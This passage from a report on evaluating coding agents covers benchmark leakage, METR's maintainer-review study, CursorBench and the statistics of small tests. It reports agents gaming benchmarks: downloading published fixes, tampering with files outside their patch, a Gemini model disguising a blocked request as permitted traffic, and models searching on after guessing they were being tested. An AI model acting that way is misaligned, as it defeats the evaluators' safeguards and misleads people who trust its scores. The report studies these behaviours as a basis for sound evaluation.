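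SWE-Bench Pro V2 has the strictest arrangement. Its harness closes the network to everything but the model and switches off any web tools that run outside the sandbox. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for comparison, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. This is far below the rate for Opus 4.8 in Cursor's study, but the harnesses and instructions differed, so the difference may not be due to the model.

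V2 and *BeyondSWE* also grade each patch in a clean container. The harness saves the agent's code changes, applies them to a fresh copy of the project and runs the hidden tests there, so nothing else the agent altered in its sandbox affects the grade. In V2 this caught several runs that had passed only because the agent had tampered with files outside its patch.

Each agent also needs a separate machine. In an earlier version of *DoGBench* (2026), a test of writing software documentation, agents retrieved the original pull request in 31% of runs, even though the benchmark had disguised the projects' identities. In another 6%, they copied from other agents' earlier transcripts, which were on the same computer.

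Transcript review can catch what these barriers miss. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using several reviewer models, giving them the reference solution and having people check what they flag. Reviewers are much better at spotting a downloaded answer than a remembered one. Ludwig and colleagues compared their judges with human readers on 400 of Qwen3.8's transcripts. The judges and readers agreed on whether a shortcut had succeeded in 93% of cases when the model had web access, but in only 70% when it didn't and memory was the main shortcut left.

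### Searching where there is nothing to find

Many agents try to look up the answer even when a closed sandbox prevents them from succeeding. Ludwig and colleagues tested models on SWE-bench Multilingual with no web access and no later commits in the container, and the models still attempted a shortcut in 59% to 91% of runs.

In *Coding or Cheating*, Gui (2026) looked for the same behaviour outside the public benchmarks by giving nine models 20 hard tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The agents could read the code and propose a fix, but had no access to the web or to later commits. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and more models did so on the harder tasks than on the easier ones. One DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and kept searching.

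Gui's definition of cheating is fairly narrow in some respects. He treats remembering a fix and routine browsing of a project's history as honest work. But he counts some searches of the computer outside the project as cheating, though a developer might list the installed libraries for ordinary reasons.

Gui argues that models learned to search in training environments that leaked the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward when its code passes the tests. If it can pass by copying a fix, training will reinforce copying. Poolside's weekend jump is a plausible example, but he did not compare models trained with and without such leaks, so his results can't show that the leaks caused the searching.

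Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception in Gui's test. It made no attempts apart from one package query, which he considers normal for a task about a build system. He concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Cursor's study contradicts this, because Opus 4.8 retrieved fixes in most of its runs there, far more often than it needed to and not only as a last resort. Opus 4.8 may search much less when the web is closed, or the difference may come from the harness and effort setting.

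### What a closed sandbox leaves out

Developers routinely search the web for documentation, library source code and solutions to similar problems. They also read a project's history to find out why the code is as it is. An agent that does these things well is more useful, but a closed sandbox can't measure how well it does them.

Blocking web access also removes information from some tasks. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that issues sometimes link to other issues or to images, which its agents could not open. It bans web access anyway, on the grounds that leakage is the greater risk. It also bans two common commands for reading a project's history. Where these can't be disabled, a successful run that used one is counted as a failure, so an agent could fail for reading a commit made years before the bug.

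CAISI found that agents mostly used the internet to install packages, which an evaluator can do in advance. It has decided to run its coding tests fully offline. This seems reasonable for SWE-bench tasks, since a developer working on a bug in 2019 could not have read a fix written later. But that developer could search the web as it was in 2019, which none of these sandboxes provides, so an offline agent has less information than the developer had.

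Original tasks reduce the conflict because they have no published fix to find. On DeepSWE, a set of such tasks, the models in Ludwig and colleagues' study attempted shortcuts in 56% to 89% of runs when they had web access, but solved the task that way in no more than 8% of runs. Removing web access lowered their scores by 1.5 to 4.4 points.

### Whether lookup is cheating

The standard instructions in Ludwig and colleagues' study neither permitted nor prohibited looking up the solution. If a developer's copy of a library has a bug that the library's maintainers have already fixed, it is sensible to use their fix. An agent that does the same in a test may be doing what its users would want, but its score no longer measures whether it can fix a bug that nobody has solved.

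Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it works in practice, in a way that undermines the measurement. An agent can meet this definition without breaking a rule or intending to deceive. The definition works well for deciding whether a score is valid, but it is a poor basis for judging the agent's behavior because it leaves out what the instructions said and whether the agent tried to get around a barrier. In one V2 run, for example, a Gemini model disguised a blocked request as permitted traffic, which is harder to excuse than an ordinary web search.

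A clear rule against looking up answers makes an agent's conduct easier to judge and also makes the agent less likely to look. Ludwig and colleagues told agents to write their own solutions, not to search for existing ones or recall them from memory, and warned that any solution that broke the rule would be discarded. With the web open, attempts to look up solutions fell from 61–90% of runs to 10–14%. Scores were within about two points of those with the web closed, so for these three models the rule worked nearly as well as blocking access.

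However, the judges probably missed some violations. In a sample of 100 runs by Qwen3.8 under the rule, human readers found 33 successful shortcuts and the judges found 10. The sample favoured tasks with mixed results, so the true rate is likely lower than 33%. Poolside tried a one-sentence rule on a version of its model that was especially prone to lookup, which reduced the behaviour but did not stop it.

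Benchmarks have often left evaluators to decide what agents may look up and how to configure network access. CAISI could find no clear recommendation in the documentation for SWE-bench Verified, so it had to read other evaluators' published transcripts to learn that they were running the benchmark offline.

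## METR's study of whether maintainers would merge passing code

Even if an agent has never seen the fix, can't look it up, and passes a fair set of tests, the project's maintainers might refuse its code because it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something the tests don't cover. SWE-bench would count the task as solved. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. The study estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

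The tasks are old and public, so the models may have memorized some of the fixes. Maintainers had already accepted those fixes, so memorization should have made the models' changes more acceptable. The gap could well be larger on unfamiliar tasks.

### How the reviews worked

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes to 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The changes came from five models run in Epoch AI's harness: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's counts for each model add up to 265 changes that passed the tests. The other 31 seem to be failed changes that METR used only for a separate check.

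The maintainers saw each change as a pull request in a private GitHub copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it. The maintainers accepted the change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how far it had got towards being mergeable, from 0% to 100%. Two of METR's choices favour the models. It removed leftover debugging files, and it asked reviewers to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any.

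### Why 34% counts as 50%

Review is partly a matter of taste, so maintainers will reject some good code. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. Most of the rejected changes were probably close to acceptable, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes at least 80% of the way to mergeable.

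METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's changes, its normalised score is 34/68, or 50%. The test score needs no adjustment, because every original change passes the tests.

The division assumes that maintainers reject good AI code for reasons of taste as often as they reject good human code, which is plausible but hard to check. Reviewers may also have accepted some of the human changes because they recognised them from the projects' public history. That would make the baseline too high and the normalised gap too large.

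### A gap of 24 points

On average, the normalised acceptance rate was 24.2 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without normalisation, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after normalisation. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI changes that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

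The standard error of 2.7 leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline, which comes from only 47 changes. By the formula in the first section, the baseline's 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 81%. The gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 with one of 81%. It would disappear only if maintainers accepted just 39% of good human code, so there is almost certainly a gap, but its size is much less certain than the standard error suggests.

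The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the differences between projects may reflect the reviewer as much as the project.

METR also converted both measures into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
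| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The individual values are unreliable because SWE-bench Verified has few very short or very long tasks, so METR had to extrapolate. METR stands by only one conclusion from them, that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

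The gap between passing tests and being mergeable may be wider on bigger tasks. In METR's earlier, smaller study, *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of 18 issues, but none of the changes that METR's own staff reviewed could be merged without further work. The human fixes for those issues averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

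### Why maintainers rejected the changes

Reviewers who rejected a change chose among three main reasons: it failed to solve the issue, it broke other code, or it was poorly written, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards.

Better tests could catch many of the first two kinds, but the grader has to read the code to find poor writing. If an agent working on the expenses library splits every bill correctly but uses a thirty-line loop that repeats a function the library already has, no test of the result will find anything wrong.

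The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to solve the issue. Claude 4 Opus's acceptance rate was barely higher, but many more of its rejected changes had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 passed nearly as many tests as Sonnet 4.5 but wrote substantially worse code than the Claude models, which a leaderboard based on tests would not show.

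*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes refactoring tasks (reorganising code without changing what it does), shows a similar pattern. Every model it compared would pass 60% to 80% of those tasks if graded by tests alone. Scores were much lower, and further apart, when the grader also applied written criteria, such as whether the code was easy to maintain and whether the agent had cleaned up after itself.

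### Whether the gap is growing

Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20, so the difference could be chance. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release. For scikit-learn, the trend went the other way. METR treats these results as weak evidence.

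The gap could also grow without passing code getting worse. If maintainers always accepted 58% of passing changes after the adjustment, a rise in test scores from 40% to 60% would widen the gap from 17 points to 25.

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* uses the same data to draw the bolder conclusion that language models "have not improved in their programming abilities for over a year". It compares possible trends by using each to predict every model's acceptance rate from those of the other four. A flat line had the smallest squared error (0.0100), followed by a single step up in late 2024 (0.0117) and METR's rising line (0.0129).

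Five data points can't support that conclusion. The flat line even scored better than the step the author himself saw in the chart, probably because this kind of method penalizes added complexity when data are scarce. Four of the five models came out in 2025, and they are a mix of flagship and mid-range models from two companies. Acceptance rates also miss some progress. When Claude 4 Opus turned failed tests into working but untidy code, its acceptance rate barely moved, though a developer would much rather tidy a working fix than start again. Still, the post is right that METR's data show no clear rise in acceptance during 2025.

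### One attempt, without feedback

The agents had one attempt at each issue. A human contributor usually revises a change after a maintainer comments on it, and the human changes in the baseline were the versions that the projects finally merged. METR therefore does not claim that models cannot write mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. We can infer little from the 33% about how often a developer working with an agent ends up with an acceptable change.

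The reviews were also less realistic because they lacked the automated checks of tests and style that projects normally run on every pull request. These checks would not work on such old code, so METR told the reviewers that the changes had passed a set of tests and asked them to do their best. The issues were old, and a project's standards may have changed since. METR used only one harness, in an older version where models tended to score below the developers' own figures. All five models have long been superseded.

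METR suggests that the gap makes one of its earlier findings a little less surprising. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on their tasks when they used AI, although the best models could already pass around half of SWE-bench Verified. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that METR's follow-up gave no reliable answer on whether AI still slows developers down, mainly because more developers declined to take part, unwilling to work without AI.

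### One valid solution in 27 issues

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed changes covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid solution on only one issue (3.7%). This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, in which it judged 59.4% of 138 tasks flawed.

OpenAI and METR looked at different tasks. OpenAI audited only those that o3 had repeatedly failed. METR took its failed changes from a pilot and a later check, and did not pick them for difficulty. The models METR studied were mostly weaker than today's and failed many fair tasks because their code was wrong.

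Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models read the description and tests of every task in SWE-bench Verified. They flagged a task if both models thought its tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. On tasks already known to be overly strict or fair, this method caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 23% of the whole benchmark, including 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 leaderboard submissions had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions had solved. A sample of the hardest tasks will therefore make the benchmark look mostly broken even if most of it is sound.

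The groups also counted different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a valid solution, while METR counted only failed changes that solved the issue and were good enough to merge. Suppose METR's 27 issues had been as bad as OpenAI's, with tests that demanded too much on about 15 of them. If half the failed changes on those 15 solved the issue, and maintainers accepted 39% of working changes as usual, METR would have found about three such changes, so finding one would not be very surprising.

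With so few issues, the true rate could be from about 1% to 18%. Accounting for valid but rejected solutions would reduce METR's normalised gap by about two points at a rate of 3.7%, and would still leave a gap of about 13 points at 18%. METR's own correction also made little difference.

Aggarwal and Hu's other results make the higher end a little more believable. They had a model loosen the tests of the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 failed changes, of which 61% then passed. But some of those changes were probably wrong, because 29% of failed changes also passed when the model had to loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged. Passing a looser test also doesn't mean that a maintainer would merge the code.

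### Newer models

Test scores on SWE-bench Verified have risen above 95% since METR collected its changes, and one maintainer's experience with one project suggests that the code has improved too. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests he receives. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that over the past year AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right.

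Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, measured unnecessary code, a common complaint, in 6,728 passing changes by 18 recent models. They removed each block of changed code in turn and counted it as unneeded if the tests still passed. On average, 89% of the blocks in an agent's change were needed, compared with 86% for the original developers. A stricter check put developers ahead by 4.5 points, but it used the developers' own changes as part of the standard, which favours them. Agents seem to be fairly close to developers on both checks. Models' test scores were almost unrelated to how much unneeded code they wrote, and most of that code changed what the program did, so a reviewer could not safely skip it. No human reviewers took part, so we don't know whether maintainers would have merged these changes.

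Real merges can be a much weaker test of code than review by a maintainer who doesn't know where it came from, because developers may be merging their own agents' work. In June 2026 a US export directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 of these users on GitHub. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.3. But about 93% of their pull requests had been merged within a week even before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% themselves, so these merges show that they were satisfied with their own agents' work.

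Some problems appear only after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged pull requests written by agents and found that their odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human work in the same projects. The pull requests that later needed fixes looked almost the same as the rest when they were merged.

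## CursorBench and replayed sessions: tests made from private work

METR's reviewers read code as a maintainer would, but the code consists of fixes for old bugs in famous projects. Cursor, whose study of Claude Opus 4.8 is discussed above, takes the tasks for its own benchmark, CursorBench, from its engineers' daily work. CursorBench avoids several faults of the SWE-bench family, but nobody outside Cursor can run it, and Cursor uses it to rank its own models alongside its competitors'.

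### The argument for realistic sandboxes

Fixes for public tasks end up in training data and on the web. Closing the sandbox stops an agent from looking them up, but it also removes tools that developers use every day. Jain therefore prefers tasks from private code, because an agent can use its normal tools without finding a published fix. If the tasks also come from real developer requests, the scores should better measure how well an agent does the work users want.

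The earlier sections leave little doubt that public tasks leak, although leakage adds fewer points than the number of copied answers suggests.

It is less clear how much a closed sandbox distorts the work. In Ludwig and colleagues' study, models scored only a few points lower on original tasks when they had no web access. An offline test therefore seems a fair approximation of work on a self-contained bug. The drop is probably larger when the work depends on a recent library or an outside service, but few benchmarks contain such tasks.

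Private tasks have no public answer, but the fix is usually in the company's repository and pull requests, and perhaps in a chat between two engineers. An agent with an employee's usual access could find it there, much as Opus 4.8 found fixes on GitHub. Anthropic noticed something similar in its internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the Git history left over from earlier attempts. An evaluator must still remove later commits and block the company's internal sites, but can leave the public web open. This is a gain, though a smaller one than "normal tools" suggests.

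The tasks match some users' requests better than others'. Cursor's engineers build a code editor and train AI models. A team that maintains a hospital's payroll software makes different requests, so scores on Cursor's work may not help that team choose a model.

### From a developer's request to a task

Cursor's tool Cursor Blame traces committed code back to the request that led an agent to write it. As Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, this gives the evaluator a real prompt and a finished solution. Many of CursorBench's tasks come from Cursor's own codebase, and the company refreshes the set every few months.

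This method probably favours requests that agents can handle. If an agent failed and the developer gave up on the idea, there is no committed code to trace. The committed code may also reflect corrections the developer made later in the session, and an agent that sees only the first request would have to guess them.

CursorBench tasks have short descriptions but require large changes. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks used for comparison. The median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional interview with the Cursor engineer Nate Schmidt, describes one prompt that consists of a pasted error report and the word "fix", and another that blames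 the wrong part of the code to test whether the model challenges the user's mistake.

The technical report describes one task in detail. A program tries an operation up to three times. A developer complains that the program reported failure after three attempts, even though the second and third succeeded. The developer points the agent to about 35 lines of code and the production logs, and asks it to fix the problem.

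The logs contain unrelated warnings from other services, and the cause isn't visible in the source code either. Before the program runs, a build tool called esbuild translates the code into an older form of JavaScript, and version 0.20.2 mistranslates one kind of declaration. In the translated code, the error from a failed attempt stays in memory when the next attempt begins, so the program raises the old error again even after a later attempt succeeds.

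To solve this, an agent has to compare the logs with the source, suspect the build tool and inspect its output. A developer would probably also search esbuild's release notes for known bugs. This search would be ordinary research, because the notes would not contain Cursor's fix, but a closed sandbox would prevent it.

### Grading a vague request

An agent could repair the retry loop by upgrading esbuild or by rewriting the code to avoid the faulty translation. Hidden tests written for one fix might reject the other. SWE-bench Pro handles this by adding requirements to the task description, but that would remove the difficulty CursorBench is meant to test. Cursor instead grades with agents, which can inspect a solution nobody anticipated.

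Agentic graders also make mistakes. They may accept a plausible but incorrect diagnosis or reject an unusual fix that works. In his post, Jain calls the scoring reliable but does not report how often the graders agree with human engineers. METR compared its maintainers' verdicts with a human baseline, and a similar check would make Cursor's scores easier to interpret.

The leaderboard scores measure correctness. Cursor has separate tests for other behaviour, including one that checks whether a model leaves the code unchanged when a developer has only asked a question. Another interrupts the agent partway through its work to see how it handles new instructions.

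The sandbox is unusually close to the product. Each run gets a virtual machine with a full development environment, including a browser. The agent uses the same tools as in Cursor, supported by a copy of the company's production servers. A proxy restricts what the agent can reach over the network.

### Current scores and the effect of a refresh

CursorBench is far from saturated. Cursor's leaderboard for version 4.1 covers twelve models at several effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. The table shows seven of the 53 results.

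| Model and effort | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 65.4% | $10.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 61.3% | $48.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58.1% | $11.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 54.5% | $3.87 |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 48.6% | $10.19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | 48.4% | $1.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 40.9% | $7.60 |

The leaderboard doesn't give the number of tasks or an error margin for each score, though it includes a caveat that small differences may mean nothing. The cost figures are more immediately useful, since they show that Opus 5.5 costs three times as much per task at its highest setting as at "high" and scores 3.6 points more.

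The refreshes have kept scores down. Version 3.0 tested editing, refactoring and bug fixes. Cursor then added planning, code review and instruction-following, and version 4.0 introduced longer tasks, such as investigations and managing long-running jobs. On version 3.2 the best score was 70.8%, for Grok 4.6, according to a post by Elon Musk that 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026). Version 4.0 was in use by September 10, less than three weeks later, and the same models score much lower in Cursor's table for it.

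| Model and effort | Version 3.2 | Version 4.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, extra high | 70.8% | 41.4% | 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, max | 70.0% | 46.6% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 67.2% | 41.7% | 25.5 |

Grok 4.6 fell from first to last among these three models. It may have been better suited to short tasks than long ones, or its developers may have tuned it to tasks like those in the old version. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

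Even the small revision from 4.0 to 4.1, which changed the instruction-following tasks and lengthened the time limit, lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's score at medium effort from 39.2% to 34.3%. The harness changes too. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) notes that, according to the system card for Fable 5.2, Cursor credited part of that model's score to improvements to the prompts and harness. Like SWE-rebench, CursorBench is therefore reasonably good for comparing models tested together but poor for measuring progress over a year.

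### Whether the scores predict users' experience

If CursorBench is more realistic, its scores should predict how well models serve developers. Jain reports that its rankings follow Cursor's measures of user experience more closely than public benchmarks' rankings do. Those measures combine signals about the quality of the agent's output and how developers interact with it. But the text of his post gives no correlation coefficient and doesn't define the signals precisely, so outsiders can't judge how strong the relationship is.

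Jain also points out that CursorBench separates models that score almost the same elsewhere. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, although GPT-5 was the larger and generally stronger model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* supports his point with results from March 2026, in which the scores of seven models from other companies spanned 28 points on CursorBench but only 12 on SWE-bench Multilingual, both run with Cursor's harness.

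A benchmark can spread models' scores widely and still rank the models wrongly. Claude Opus 4.5 beat GPT-5.2 by 5.5 points on SWE-bench Multilingual but trailed it by 8.1 on CursorBench. One result must be a worse guide to which model Cursor's users found more helpful, and only Cursor has the data to determine which result that is.

Cursor runs controlled experiments on its users, which provide better evidence than a correlation. In one, it removed the agent's semantic search, a tool that finds code by meaning instead of exact words, and found that the tool mattered most for questions about large codebases. Such experiments can also catch changes that a grader approves but developers dislike.

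The choice of outcome also matters. In Hua's study, merge rates barely changed when developers lost access to Claude Fable 5, so a benchmark could measure ability accurately and still fail to predict merge rates. Cursor could publish each model's score next to its user measures, with error margins. That would largely settle whether the scores predict those measures, without revealing any private code.

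### A referee with a team in the match

Cursor's Composer 2 came second of ten models on CursorBench in March, behind GPT-5.4. It came fifth on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor had trained it in the same harness that runs CursorBench, on tasks chosen to resemble its users' requests, so its better result there is not surprising. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a commentary from DeepLearning.AI, regards this fit as a benefit to users, because the model and the software work better together. That is true for developers who use Composer in Cursor, but the score probably exaggerates how good the model is for those who use a different harness.

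The conflict of interest has since grown. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14 (Cursor, 2026), and Cursor trained Grok 4.7 jointly with SpaceXAI. The published results show no obvious favouritism. Grok 4.6 fell in the rankings under version 4.0, and Grok 4.7's best score ranks eighth among the twelve models on the current list.

Only Cursor can run CursorBench, so the benchmark depends on Cursor's business relationships, and the purchase may have affected which models appear in it. In August, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would stop supplying models to Cursor, with November 12 as the proposed date. The newest OpenAI model in version 4.1 is GPT-5.6 Sol, although GPT-6 Astra was already available in October. The end of the contract probably explains why GPT-6 Astra is missing.

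Outsiders cannot verify CursorBench scores. Epoch AI copies its CursorBench results from Cursor's leaderboard, and LLMReference labels each result as not independently reproducible. Nobody outside the company can audit the tasks as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro. Since careful teams left many broken tasks in public benchmarks, CursorBench presumably has some too. Cursor could let an outside auditor examine a sample under a confidentiality agreement to estimate the error rate without making the tasks public.

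Private code can also get into training data. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that CursorBench completely avoids such contamination. But Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the model's training had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of the Cursor codebase. The snapshot would have contained the finished code for any task that predated it. Cursor said that this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size, left the model out of the comparison and removed the data for future models.

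Cursor was open about the error, but outsiders could hardly have found it themselves. According to the same announcement, Grok 4.5's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data covering developers' interactions with code and agents. CursorBench tasks come from the same kind of sessions. Even if Cursor removes every test task from the training data, its models will have trained on very similar work. That training also helps the models serve Cursor's users, so it isn't simply cheating, but a competitor without the data starts at a disadvantage.

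### A team's own test of 40 tasks

These objections matter much less when a company tests agents for its own use, because it has no reason to inflate a particular model's scores and the people who rely on those scores can read the tasks. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, because early improvements to an agent tend to be large enough for a small test to detect.

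Suppose a company has a private app for shared expenses and wants to choose a coding agent. It prepares 40 tasks and plans five attempts at each. It takes 24 from changes that its developers merged and ten from requests that an agent got wrong, so that the set includes failures. In the other six, the right response is to leave the code alone, for instance because the user has misunderstood a correct result. Anthropic advises including such cases because a test that rewards only action can produce an agent that acts when it shouldn't.

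One prompt reads, "trip totals are a cent off again, see log". To prepare the sandbox, the team restores the code to the commit before the fix, keeps the earlier history and deletes everything later. It installs the libraries that the app used at the time, adds the log with customers' names removed, and replaces the payment service with a simulated one. The agent can search the public web but can't reach the company's internal sites. Every attempt starts in a fresh copy of the sandbox.

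The developer's merged change serves as the reference solution. The team checks that the grader passes this change and fails the old code, which still has the bug. Two engineers also judge a few attempts separately. If they disagree about whether an attempt should pass, the team rewrites the task or the criteria.

For the grader, the team writes tests that cover many totals and group sizes. The tests check that the shares add up to the total and differ by no more than one cent, but not who pays the extra cent. A model then reads the change for problems the tests can't detect, such as a new function that duplicates an existing one. It may answer "unknown", and engineers regularly compare its verdicts with their own. Anthropic recommends ordinary tests wherever they are sufficient, and advises teams to grade the result instead of requiring a particular series of steps.

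The team should then read transcripts, especially when a score looks surprising. If a strong model fails a task on every attempt, the task is probably broken. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. It scored 95% after an Anthropic researcher found faults in the grading and the tasks, and the model ran in a less restrictive harness. Surprisingly high scores should be checked too. When Claude Fable 5 reached 72.9% on CursorBench, Schmidt's team suspected cheating, but reading the transcripts convinced them that the model had solved the tasks.

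Running 40 tasks five times each makes 200 runs. If each run costs the same as an average CursorBench task, the test would cost about $230 with Haiku 5.5 at its highest setting, $770 with Opus 5.5 at "high", or $9,600 with Fable 5.2 at its highest setting. Preparing the tasks may cost more. At four hours per task and $100 an hour, the engineers' time would cost $16,000, although the team can reuse the tasks for every new model.

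### Why more attempts don't replace more tasks

Suppose the agent always solves 16 of the 40 tasks, never solves eight, and solves the other 16 half the time. Its expected score is 60%. Two kinds of chance affect the measured score. The team might have picked easier or harder tasks, and the agent might have been lucky on the tasks it sometimes solves. With n tasks and k attempts at each, the standard error is

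SE = sqrt(V/n + W/(nk))

V, here 0.14, measures how much the true success rates differ from task to task, and W, here 0.10, is the average variance between attempts at the same task. More attempts at each task shrink only the part of the error that contains W.

| Design | Runs | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, one attempt each | 40 | 7.7 points | 45% to 75% |
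| 40 tasks, five attempts each | 200 | 6.3 points | 48% to 72% |
| 40 tasks, unlimited attempts | unlimited | 5.9 points | 48% to 72% |
| 200 tasks, one attempt each | 200 | 3.5 points | 53% to 67% |

Running five attempts on each of 40 tasks takes five times as many runs as one attempt on each, and reduces the error by less than a fifth. Using those 200 runs on 200 different tasks would reduce it by more than half. A team that treated its 200 runs on 40 tasks as independent would calculate an error of 3.5 points, which is far too low. The team also can't learn how the agent would do on database migrations from any number of attempts if none of the 40 tasks involves one.

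Repeated attempts are more useful for comparing two agents on the same tasks. Suppose a new model solves each of the 16 uncertain tasks 75% of the time instead of 50%, and matches the old model on the rest. Its expected score is 70%, ten points higher than the old model's. With one attempt per task, the standard error of that difference is 6.9 points, so the team could easily miss the improvement. With five attempts per task, the standard error is 3.5 points, and a ten-point difference would be statistically significant. Using 200 tasks with one attempt each would lower it only slightly more, to 3.1 points.

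Running each task five times also shows how consistent an agent is. The old model would solve about 79% of the 40 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only about 41% all five times. Anthropic calls the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. A developer who can try again may care more about pass@k, while a company that lets an agent work unsupervised should care more about pass^k.

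### Evaluation awareness

Evaluators have a second reason to make sandboxes realistic, which is that a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. In Cursor's jq example, the agent inferred from the sandbox that a fix already existed, which Jain thinks pushed it towards searching for the answer. He also warns that models may change their behaviour in subtler ways, which blocking web access and deleting the history would not prevent.

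In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, against 92% for the human comparison group. Both were better at recognising tests of agents than tests of chat. Because the researchers asked the models to identify tests, the result doesn't show how often models notice a test unprompted or act on that knowledge.

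Stronger models have appeared since then, and at least one, the DeepSeek model in Gui's study, guessed without being asked that it was in a benchmark.

Tasks from private work remove some of the clues that a model is being tested. The model can't recognise a famous bug, and a hurried two-line request looks less like an exam question than a long list of requirements does. An evaluator can remove more clues by replaying a session from the middle. OpenAI has built tests this way from production conversations, by having a new model write the next reply.

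Replaying a coding session is harder, because the agent acts on its surroundings. If the original agent opened a log and the new one runs a test instead, the recording has no output for that command. The evaluator needs a working copy of the files, programs and services as they were at that moment. Cursor's infrastructure can save and duplicate a whole environment, including its memory, and the company uses this in training. The developer's later messages may also make no sense after the new agent's work, because they respond to what the original agent did.

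A replay can also introduce clues that it is a test. The clock may disagree with the dates in the log, the payment service may return suspiciously tidy data, and nobody answers when the agent asks a question. More realistic replays are probably harder to recognise, but there is little evidence of this for coding agents. A direct test would mix real sessions with replays of similar ones, ask models to tell them apart, and then remove one clue at a time. If the models recognised fewer replays, the evaluator would still need to check whether the agents' behaviour changed too.

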